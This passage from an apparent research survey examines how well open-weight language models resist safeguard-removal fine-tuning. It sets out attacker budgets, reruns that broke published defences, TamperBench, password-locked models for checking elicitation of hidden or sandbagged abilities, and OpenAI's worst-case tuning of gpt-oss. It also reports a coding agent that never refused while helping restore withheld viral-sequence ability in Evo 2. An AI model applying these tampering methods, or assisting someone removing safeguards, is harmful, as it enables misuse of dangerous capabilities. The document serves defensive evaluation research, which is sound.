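Zloczower and colleagues produced cost curves for defended models. They first surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorted them into those that try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour and those that try to make harmful training ruin its general ability. In both groups, the developer plans for a limited attacker. Some defences protect the model against small changes to its weights or internal activity, or against a simulated attack of a few steps. Others remove harmful information from the model's internal activity, or tie harmful learning to a loss of ability. After release, nothing keeps the attacker within those limits, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that resistance would fade as training continued.

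They tested this prediction for six of the defences in 72 runs on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They also attacked the undefended originals in the same way. Every run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps. At 21 checkpoints, they scored the answers to 1,000 held-out harmful prompts and measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

Harmfulness rose in every run, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, it ended between 0.515 and 0.527 for the six defended models and at 0.528 for the undefended one, so the defences made almost no difference. On Llama-2, the harmfulness of a model defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its measured ability improved.

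In most of the defended models, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model. Evaluators would have seen the rise in those models after about 1,100 steps.

The clearest exception is VAA, a defence that perturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the examples the model is most likely to forget. On Zephyr it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but even before the attack the defended model answered only 42.5 per cent of the ability questions correctly, against 66.4 per cent for the original. On Qwen3 with VAA at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, as ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the level of guessing. CTRAP, which is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, gave a more borderline result on Zephyr. Harmfulness reached 0.521 and ability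 fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a relative loss of 13 per cent, so the final checkpoint fails a 10 per cent utility constraint but passes a 20 per cent one.

These curves vary only the length of training. Zloczower and colleagues used a fixed dataset, one method and one random seed per run, so the results don't show what more varied data or a better-chosen attack would achieve. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 337 steps, so a shorter run with its own schedule might have done damage sooner. It is also unknown whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. Few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000, and Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from Carlini and colleagues' work on adversarial attacks that evaluators should check whether doubling the number of iterations raises the attack's success.

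### Ten thousand steps and the price of data

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering with a longer attack, fine-tuning filtered and unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter models on scientific papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one comparison, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. The models were small, had no chat training and answered mostly multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for larger assistants.

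O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough and call it "not a very large amount". The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $120 at $3.60 per GPU-hour.

They expect data to be the harder obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and the biology part they used for the attack has 24,453 documents. They estimate that a comparable collection might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work, and more if the material had to be truly dangerous. If so, giving the test attacker a ready-made dataset is already generous, whatever the step limit.

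But data that is expensive to create can be cheap to copy. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. They estimate that the protein data behind it cost about $12 billion to collect, but later developers could use the same data without paying for it again. The test attacker's data budget should therefore reflect what attackers would have to pay, which depends on whether suitable material is public. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the effect of dataset quality on an attack's success is still poorly understood, so evaluators can't yet predict a score from the amount spent on data.

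### Expertise and AI assistance

Two teams with the same data and GPU-hours can get very different results. Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B with supervised LoRA fine-tuning at two learning rates. Harmfulness on the StrongREJECT requests rose from 6 per cent to 64 and 66 per cent, but the MMLU-Pro score fell from 57 to 50 and 42. Reinforcement learning with LoRA raised harmfulness to 78 per cent and left MMLU-Pro at 56. If an attack may reduce utility by at most 10 per cent relative to the original score, only the reinforcement-learning attack would count.

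Evaluators can record a team's experience, working hours and number of trials, but skill has no standard unit. AI agents that write code and run experiments make skill even harder to specify, because they now do much of the engineering. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing safeguards from open-weight models used to take time and deep expertise but became much more accessible within months.

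Agents are improving quickly on harmless benchmarks. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives an untuned model, a target test such as school mathematics or coding, and ten hours on one H100. It must find the data, choose the method and train the model without human help. Rank and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the untuned models scored 7.5 per cent on average, the developers' own tuned versions 51.1, and the best agent's versions 23.2. The agent's result was not much better than the 18.1 per cent that the untuned models reached with a few worked examples in the prompt. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0 per cent for a team of specialised agents and 36.2 for a general coding agent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best result had gone from closing 36 per cent of the gap between the untuned models and the developers' versions to closing 72 per cent.

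The comparison with developers favors the agents, since each agent prepares a model for one test and a developer has to prepare one for a wide range of uses. But an attacker's goal is also narrow. The runs were cheap too, each using up to $30 of GPU time. One that Rank and colleagues describe in detail took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent.

The most direct 2026 evidence on attacker expertise comes from Righetti and colleagues. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, but its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Black, a biosecurity expert, had earlier spent several weeks fine-tuning it to restore part of the missing ability. In March 2026, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the result with the coding agent Claude Code. It took her one weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused.

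Righetti and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real sequences better. Fine-tuning lowered it from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viruses used for training but only from 3.60 to 3.09 on held-out viruses, and the second drop was not statistically significant. They think the fine-tuned model adds little risk because better public models already exist.

Comparing a weekend with several weeks probably overstates how much time the agent saved. Lukosiute had fine-tuning code another team had published after Black's work, and there was no control group working without an agent. She was also a professional engineer who could review the agent's plan and choose the hardware. The agent also made mistakes. After a restart, for example, it failed to remove a faulty sequence it had caught earlier. The case is good evidence that an agent can replace much field-specific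 knowledge, but weak evidence about people who have never trained a model.

Two attempts on Kimi K2.5, a very large open-weight model, suggest how much effort skilled people need. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that an independent evaluation in April 2026 weakened the model's refusals by fine-tuning, using less than $500 in compute and about ten hours of work. In *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, the researcher spent $650 on GPU time and expected a repeat to cost at most $150, so at least three quarters of the money went on learning how to handle a model that was about a month old. An evaluator who reports only the final successful run would omit that cost, though later attackers may also avoid it if someone publishes the code.

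AI can automate the search for attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), an automated research agent, mostly by improving and tuning known ideas, produced prompt-based attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

None of these results measures how many hours an agent saves an attacker of a given skill. Researchers could measure this safely by randomly assigning people with different amounts of experience to work with or without an agent on a harmless task, such as removing the refusals from models that Nikolić and colleagues trained to refuse school mathematics questions. Until then, evaluators can at least list in the budget the agent, its version, the date, the number of trials and the experience of the people who supervised the agent. A label based on tests by an expert team without agents may soon understate what a beginner with a good agent can do.

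### One realistic budget or several levels

Evaluators could set one budget of data, compute and expertise that represents a realistic attacker and use it for every model. This makes the results easy to compare and prevents anyone from reporting only the budget that gives the result they prefer. It also avoids spending money on simulating attackers who may not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.

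But the same report identifies highly motivated malicious actors as a concern, and one budget can't represent both groups. Developers can also design a defence that holds until just beyond a fixed budget, as W's does in the invented example if the limit is 4 GPU-hours. A budget that was realistic in March may be too small by November if agents keep improving at the pace of the PostTrainBench scores.

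The alternative is to test at several labelled levels. The levels below are illustrative.

| Level | Data | Compute | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 public examples | 2 H200-hours | A beginner with a coding agent, one day |
| Middle | 80,000 public passages | 20 runs of 35 H200-hours | A machine-learning engineer with a coding agent, two weeks |
| High | New material from specialists | $1 million | A team experienced in reinforcement learning, several months |

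The middle level allows twenty attempts at an attack the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues ran. The high level is close to the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. Testing at levels like these shows whether rankings change from one level to another, and readers can use the results for the attackers that concern them.

Cost is the main objection. Validating a predictor on 30 models would take about $216 of GPU time at the low level, $75,600 at the middle and $30 million at the high, excluding staff and data. Labels will therefore be scarcest for the strongest attackers, where a predictor would save the most. The levels are also somewhat arbitrary, especially in the last column, because a beginner with an excellent agent may do better than an engineer with a poor one.

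Testing at several attacker levels is still better for validation, provided that evaluators name the level that will decide a release before they see any results. They can run the low level on every model, the middle level on most, and the high level on a few that differ in size, developer and type of defence. If prices fall or better agents appear, they can base the decision on a higher level and reuse the labels they already have for it.

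## When an attack counts as best effort

Cost curves show how much an attack gains from a larger budget, but evaluators can also use a budget badly. An incompetent attack gives the model a low label, which makes the model look safe. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to rating burglar-resistant safes. A safe earns the rating TL-15 if it withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The tools and the time are the budget. The test needs an expert because almost any safe would withstand a clumsy burglar for that long.

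An attack counts as best effort, within a tolerance ε, if the evaluators have good evidence that the shortfall g, the gap between the strongest possible attack's result and the recorded label, is at most ε. How small ε must be depends on the label. If the danger threshold is 0.50, a label of 0.45 clears the model only if ε is below 0.05, while a label of 0.20 clears it if ε is below 0.30. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that users may not need to change the weights, because they can manipulate prompts or internal representations instead. Evaluators must therefore state which attacks their claim covers.

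Evaluators can't observe g, but four tests can reveal that it is large:

1. More search stops helping. Doubling the number of trials raises the best result by less than ε.
2. The result holds when the evaluators change the random seed, the training software and the settings.
3. The same attack method recovers a capability that the evaluators know a model is hiding.
4. An independent team with the same budget finds nothing stronger.

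An attack that fails any of them is not yet best effort. Passing all four doesn't prove that g is small, since everyone involved may have overlooked the same idea.

### Two defences that did not survive a second test

In 2024 two defences seemed to make open-weight models resistant to fine-tuning attacks. RepNoise trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR scrambles representations of hazardous material in a similar way, then trains the model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to prove robust under its tests, which consisted of 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

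Qi and colleagues attacked the published models again using only fine-tuning, mostly with the developers' own settings. The original RepNoise code kept the training examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher of three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the same attack on the undefended model.

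Qi and colleagues found the same problem with TAR. The defended model answered about 25 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 per cent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, all three exceeded 60 per cent at least once, close to the original model's accuracy. The developers' figures fell within the range of these repeats, so they had reported their results correctly, but each figure was a single result from a very wide distribution.

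Seeds remain a problem. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with another defence, BECON, under two attack settings. The table shows harmfulness after the attack, and lower scores are safer.

| Attack setting | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 44.35 |
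| Longer training | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 27.47 |
| Changed learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 46.21 |
| Changed learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 34.33 |

RepNoise looks safer than BECON in both settings with the first seed alone, but BECON looks safer in both with either of the other seeds. The means for the changed learning rate are almost equal, but an attacker who runs the attack three times can keep the most harmful model, which scores 46.21 against RepNoise and 34.33 against BECON.

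The choice of training software also affected the attack. Qi and colleagues replaced the RepNoise developers' own training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, keeping the data and main settings the same. The attack became more reliable and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The two programs differed only in details, such as which parts of an example count towards the loss.

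Some attacks on TAR failed after the training loss jumped in the first few steps. The first updates to the weights were extremely large, which caused the jump and probably damaged the model. When the training started more gently, the jump largely disappeared and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. Evaluators should therefore check the loss curve of a failed attack before they credit the defence, because a competent attacker would fix unstable training and try again.

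The clearest evidence that the models had kept the knowledge came from fine-tuning them on data that contained none of what the defenses were supposed to remove. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the material that TAR was supposed to leave intact restored much of its accuracy on WMDP.

An early version of TAR failed without any attack. It scored 25 per cent when the questions came in the benchmark's standard format and the grader compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored more than 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies. The developers' next version fixed this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

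Averaging results across attacks had also hidden TAR's failures. Twenty of the 28 attacks used the same data and differed only in their settings. LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the defence, as the developers had found, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25 per cent and two raised it to 60, the mean would be 27.5 per cent. That would look like a success for the defence, although an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

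These case studies cover two defences on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they can't show how often published durability claims are wrong. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, provides some wider evidence. It found that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in tests by other teams the best defence withstood only several hundred. One likely reason is that developers test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it.

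Independent tests have their own bias, because breaking a defence makes a more interesting paper than failing to break it. Developers who want to use the fourth test as evidence should commission the attack in advance and agree to publish the result either way. The outside team also needs the full computing time, because failing to find a stronger attack with a tenth of it is weak evidence that none exists.

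### Forty trials on twenty-one models

TamperBench builds some of these lessons into a standard procedure. Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering:

- Five fine-tune on harmful examples in English. One changes all the weights, one uses LoRA, and three use LoRA with a fixed jailbreak phrase added to each example, which is called jailbreak-tuning.
- One fine-tunes on harmful examples translated into French.
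- Two fine-tune on harmless text from books, to imitate a user who damages the safeguards by accident.
- One leaves the weights alone and optimises numerical inputs that no ordinary text could produce.

A program chose the learning rate, training length, prompt format and other settings for the fine-tuning attacks using Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial based on earlier results. According to an appendix, the attack on numerical inputs had no search because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. That leaves eight searches of 40 trials each, or 320 trials per model rather than 360.

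For each of the 21 models, the search found at least one attack that scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT while staying within the 10 per cent limit on lost ability. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model had already lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score.

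One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. Evaluators who ran only that attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven. The six harmful fine-tuning attacks had similar average scores, from 0.76 to 0.84, so trying all of them would often have gained little. The smallest models scored lower, mostly because they wrote worse answers. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused about as often as Qwen3-8B-Base, with average refusal scores of 0.12 and 0.10.

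In a smaller experiment, Hossain and colleagues tested whether more search would help. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA in three ways, running 70 trials for each. With 64 harmful examples, the best trials scored about 0.63. Scores did not improve when the search could choose among additional optimisers, the rules that turn the loss into changes to the weights. Increasing the number of examples to 3,000 raised the best scores to about 0.70.

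Whether 0.63 is close to best effort depends on how many examples the attacker can get. It may be close if the attacker can get only 64, because the search had probably levelled off. But if the attacker can get 3,000, a team that stopped after trying more optimisers would have mistaken a limit of its dataset for a limit of the model. Evaluators who report a plateau should therefore say what they varied.

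TamperBench's search also leaves room for stronger attacks because it optimises only for harmfulness. It applies the limit on lost ability afterwards, when it picks the winner, so it may spend many trials on settings that ruin the model. A search that accounted for ability from the start might find better attacks in the same 40 trials. Checking the model during training might also help, since the best version may appear before the end. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing resistance to fine-tuning, monitors behaviour throughout the run.

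Even a careful search for attacks can give a misleading label. Hossain and colleagues searched for a weakened attack's strongest settings on each undefended model, tuned the defences against that attack, and then searched again for attacks on the defended models. Qwen3-8B defended with Booster scored 0.07 under the weakened attack but at least 0.82 under the full LoRA attack. Tuning the defences helped less on other models. Under the weakened attack, it lowered the score of Llama-3-8B with Booster from 0.56 to 0.41, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of TAR from 0.39 to 0.22. Both also scored at least 0.82 under the full LoRA attack.

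The score of 0.07 came from a proper search and may be a good label for an attacker limited to 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data. But it is off by at least 0.75 as an estimate of what the full attack would achieve.

### The best of many runs

Searching raises a label even if no setting is better than any other, because the evaluators keep the highest of many varying results. Suppose that single runs of an attack have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n independent runs then averages

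μ + σ · mₙ,

where mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 40 runs, m₄₀ is about 2.16. If single runs average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of 40 averages

0.60 + 0.08 × 2.16 ≈ 0.77.

A predictor fitted to single runs will estimate about 0.60 for this model, which is 0.17 too low. That error can easily change a decision. If the danger threshold is 0.70, a single run has an 89 per cent chance of staying below it, but there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one of 40 runs will cross it.

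| Independent runs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best score | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The table also shows a weakness in the first test of best effort. With ε = 0.03, a search of 40 runs passes because doubling it to 80 adds only 0.02. Doubling again adds about another 0.02, so the total gain from 40 to 160 runs is about 0.04, which exceeds ε. Small gains can continue for a long time, so evaluators should extrapolate the curve to the number of trials an attacker could run.

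Some models give much more variable results than others, so adding 0.17 to every prediction would not solve the problem. In an invented example, model F has a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while model G has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.12. F looks more dangerous in a typical single run, but the best of 40 runs averages 0.66 for F and 0.81 for G. There is a similar difference between RepNoise and BECON, whose standard deviations across seeds were 14.84 and 1.66 with longer training. The solution is to fit the predictor to labels from a full search, or to predict the mean and the spread separately and calculate the best of n from them.

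The 0.77 figure is only a rough guide to what a real search would find. TamperBench's trials are not independent, because the program uses earlier results to choose later settings. It can do better than random sampling if it finds a promising region, or worse if it gets stuck in a poor one. Scores also can't exceed 1, and the limit on lost ability removes some trials. If ten of the 40 trials fail that limit and the rest are typical, the best score among the remaining 30 averages about 0.76.

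Some of the spread may come from the grading. An attacker benefits from a run that produced a more harmful model, but not from one that scored higher because of a lucky set of test questions. If grading noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 is part of the total of 0.08, the highest-scoring run will still score about 0.77 on average, but its true harmfulness will average about 0.75. Evaluators can remove this bias by grading that run again on new questions.

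### Recovering a capability hidden on purpose

More trials can't help evaluators whose whole approach is wrong. They can check the approach by using it on a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such models by fine-tuning a strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The finished model performed well only with the password.

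The evaluators then attack the locked model without using the password. One way to express the result is the share of the hidden ability that they recover:

recovery = (score after attack − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 10 per cent when locked and 60 per cent with the password, an attack that raises its score to 55 per cent has a recovery of 0.9. The evaluators can see that the attack fell 5 points short. With an ordinary model, they would have no password and could not tell whether 55 per cent was the limit.

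Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. Without the password, most of these models imitated a model with 1 billion parameters. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries so little information.

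Poor demonstrations limited the attack. When they came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level reached with the password, no matter how many demonstrations the team used. An evaluator without access to expert answers could therefore see performance plateau well below that level.

Reinforcement learning needed no demonstrations but was less reliable. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors. In mathematics, the locked model almost never produced a correct solution, so it rarely earned a reward and learned slowly or not at all. PPO, a common algorithm, was so hard to get working that the team used others. A low result from reinforcement learning may reflect a poor starting point or an unsuitable algorithm.

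Training on one locked subject also usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective. This suggests that evaluators could use harmless material to test some attacks meant to recover hazardous knowledge.

Testing an attack on a password-locked model is nearly worthless if the lock opens too easily. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that prompting and further training easily unlock such models, and that success then reflects the weakness of the lock. ("Model organisms" are models deliberately given a known flaw for study.) The paper adds separate training stages to make the models resist prompting and fine-tuning. The researchers also have to confirm that the ability survives this treatment, or there will be nothing for the attackers to find. *Eliciting sandbagged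 LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) strengthens the lock by applying circuit-breaking to a password-locked model, so that the internal representations as well as the answers change when the password is missing.

Greenblatt and colleagues name several ways these planted capabilities differ from natural ones. A password lock can work through one simple rule, while a natural capability may depend on the context in complicated ways. The strong behaviour may also be unusually easy to bring out, because the researchers have just trained the model to show it. Finally, the locked model learned its poor answers from a weak model that had itself learned to imitate the strong one. Some of its attempts are therefore good enough for reinforcement learning to build on, which would not be the case for a model that never seriously attempts the task.

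They tested one of these concerns on models with only 18 million parameters. Some models learned the task before they were locked, while others were locked from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but fine-tuning on a small number of examples still unlocked them.

These differences mostly make planted capabilities easier to recover than natural ones. An attack that fails on a password-locked model is therefore clearly too weak, but success is only modest evidence that it would work elsewhere. A defended model can provide a harder and more natural test once someone has broken the defence. Qi and colleagues raised TAR's accuracy above 60 per cent, which showed that the model retains much of the biology knowledge its base model acquired in ordinary training. Other teams can now check whether their own attacks recover it.

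Neither kind of model shows whether an attack can teach something new. Password-locked models test only whether an attack can recover abilities that the right prompt could already bring out. Evaluators who want to simulate an attacker with a large training budget need another check, such as whether the attack can teach the model a difficult but harmless subject it doesn't know.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

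Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find the worst that an attacker could do with it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own training software, which few attackers could match.

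The team first ran a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero and preserved scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, the team used reinforcement learning to train the model to search the web while reasoning. The training tasks were questions from public and internal sets and new exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts. The team compared the trained model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 whose refusals it had removed, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

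| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
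| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |

SecureBio is a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks. Its tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which appeared too late.

Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts at finding errors in procedures. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help.

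The cybersecurity attack achieved much less. The team gave the model a terminal and a web browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, the model's score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed any task without hints.

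Supervised fine-tuning did no better. The team trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, and also on versions that gpt-oss had rewritten in its own words, in case the unfamiliar style was the problem. Neither version improved performance. Letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps produced only a small gain, and no additional method raised the score by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would eventually solve more challenges, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75 per cent of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge.

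These weak results could mean that the model had little capability left to elicit or that the attacks were poor. Good evidence supports the first explanation. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, used tools clumsily and gave up too soon, and its developers had already trained it extensively on such general skills. But the training set was small, and the team describes its work on supervised fine-tuning as brief. Testing the attack on a password-locked model would have helped to decide between the two explanations. If the same fine-tuning could recover hacking skills that the team had hidden in another model, its failure on gpt-oss would be stronger evidence for the first explanation.

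Wallace and colleagues give more reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their data covered only part of each field and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their agents used simple tools, although earlier studies got better results by dividing work among several agents. An attacker might also train the model on the kinds of biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. They doubted that this would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss already performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on roughly twice as much biology material.

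In the comparison with other open-weight models, the team did not give those models the same fine-tuning or tools as gpt-oss, so it underestimated their worst cases. The error in a gain over a reference model R is g(R) − g(M), and here g(R) is probably larger. The study therefore likely overstated what gpt-oss added to the abilities attackers already had, which errs on the side of caution for a release decision. Anyone validating a predictor would still have to attack the other models equally hard, because their published scores are not attack outcomes.

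The lack of attacks on the rivals does not affect whether gpt-oss was dangerous in itself. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field, and that this finding contributed to the release. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The group's conclusion depends on how small g was for gpt-oss.

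The evidence is mixed on the four tests. Wallace and colleagues tried several methods in cybersecurity and found that none helped much, which supports the claim that more search would have gained little. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test results, so they don't show how much a second training run would have differed. The team did not report using its methods to recover a known hidden capability. Outside experts commented on the procedure, and SecureBio helped to test the fine-tuned model, but neither was a separate attack by a second team with a similar budget. Anyone with enough money can now run such an attack on the released weights.

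## Predictors read from the model without attacking it

A best-effort attack can take hundreds of training runs. Some predictors need none, because they use only the model's weights, internal activity or test scores, which an evaluator can measure before the attack. Published tests of these predictors used very different attacks, several of them short and few aimed at dangerous knowledge, so the reported success rates are hard to compare.

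### Random changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced an early predictor, VISAGE, in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They had found that small random changes to the weights of four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters left refusals intact, but that beyond a certain size of change the refusals disappeared abruptly. They call the safe region around the original weights a "safety basin". Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a model in a better basin might stay safe for longer.

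To compute VISAGE, the evaluator picks a random direction in the space of all possible weights and scales it, layer by layer, to the size of the model's own weights. The evaluator then moves the model along this direction by a fraction α between −0.5 and 0.5. At each of about 20 points the model answers 80 harmful requests, and S(α) is the percentage of answers that contain no refusal phrase. The score is

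VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)] over the points where S(α) < 100,

and Peng and colleagues take the mean over three random directions. Higher scores should mean safer models.

As written, the formula leaves out every point at which the model complied with all the requests, so it measures how safe the model is inside the basin but not how wide the basin is. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.4 and another only up to 0.1, and each complies with everything beyond that point. Both score 100, although an attacker moving in that direction would have to go four times as far with the first model.

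The labels came from two models. Peng and colleagues fully fine-tuned each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five epochs and then tested it on 520 harmful requests. The last four columns show the percentage of answers without a refusal.

| Model | VISAGE | Before the attack | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
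| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

VISAGE ranked the two models correctly under all three attacks, but these are versions of a single comparison, which a random guess would get right half the time. The difference between the models was also too small to matter for a release, since ten examples were enough to make either one comply with more than 85 per cent of the requests.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request. Removing it lowered the VISAGE score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74.1 to 20.8. The lower score is the relevant one because an attacker who has the weights can delete the system prompt. For Vicuna with its default prompt, Peng and colleagues report 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another. This 4.1-point difference is about a third of the gap between Vicuna and LLaMA2.

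Researchers still use VISAGE to compare defences. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 28.8 for a Qwen2.5-7B model tuned with the defence Vaccine, and 21.1 with ordinary LoRA tuning. Neither score measures how the model would fare under a strong attack. In the longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, a Llama-2 model defended with Vaccine became much more harmful.

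### Why random directions can miss an attack

An attacker does not change the weights at random. Training moves them in whatever direction makes the harmful answers more probable, and a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it. For two random directions in a space with n dimensions, the average size of the cosine of the angle between them is about

√(2 / (πn)).

With 7 billion weights this is about 0.00001, so a random change of length 1 moves the model only about that far along any particular direction, including the attacker's. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They had to plot the path of a fine-tuning run along the straight line from the original weights to the final ones, because random directions failed to show it.

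Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested how changing a model's weights in different directions affects its safety and abilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions left safety scores unchanged at the size of change they tested. In the most damaging direction they found, the smallest step they tried destroyed all the abilities they measured. Ordinary fine-tuning fell between these extremes. When they trained on harmful requests for just ten steps, the model's safety dropped quickly along the resulting direction, but it kept its mathematics, coding and general knowledge, which is the combination an attacker would want.

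They also proved that resistance to random changes does limit the damage from fine-tuning, but the limit is very loose. Suppose that a model keeps its safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, the average score of the noisy model can fall by at most

D / (σ√(2π)).

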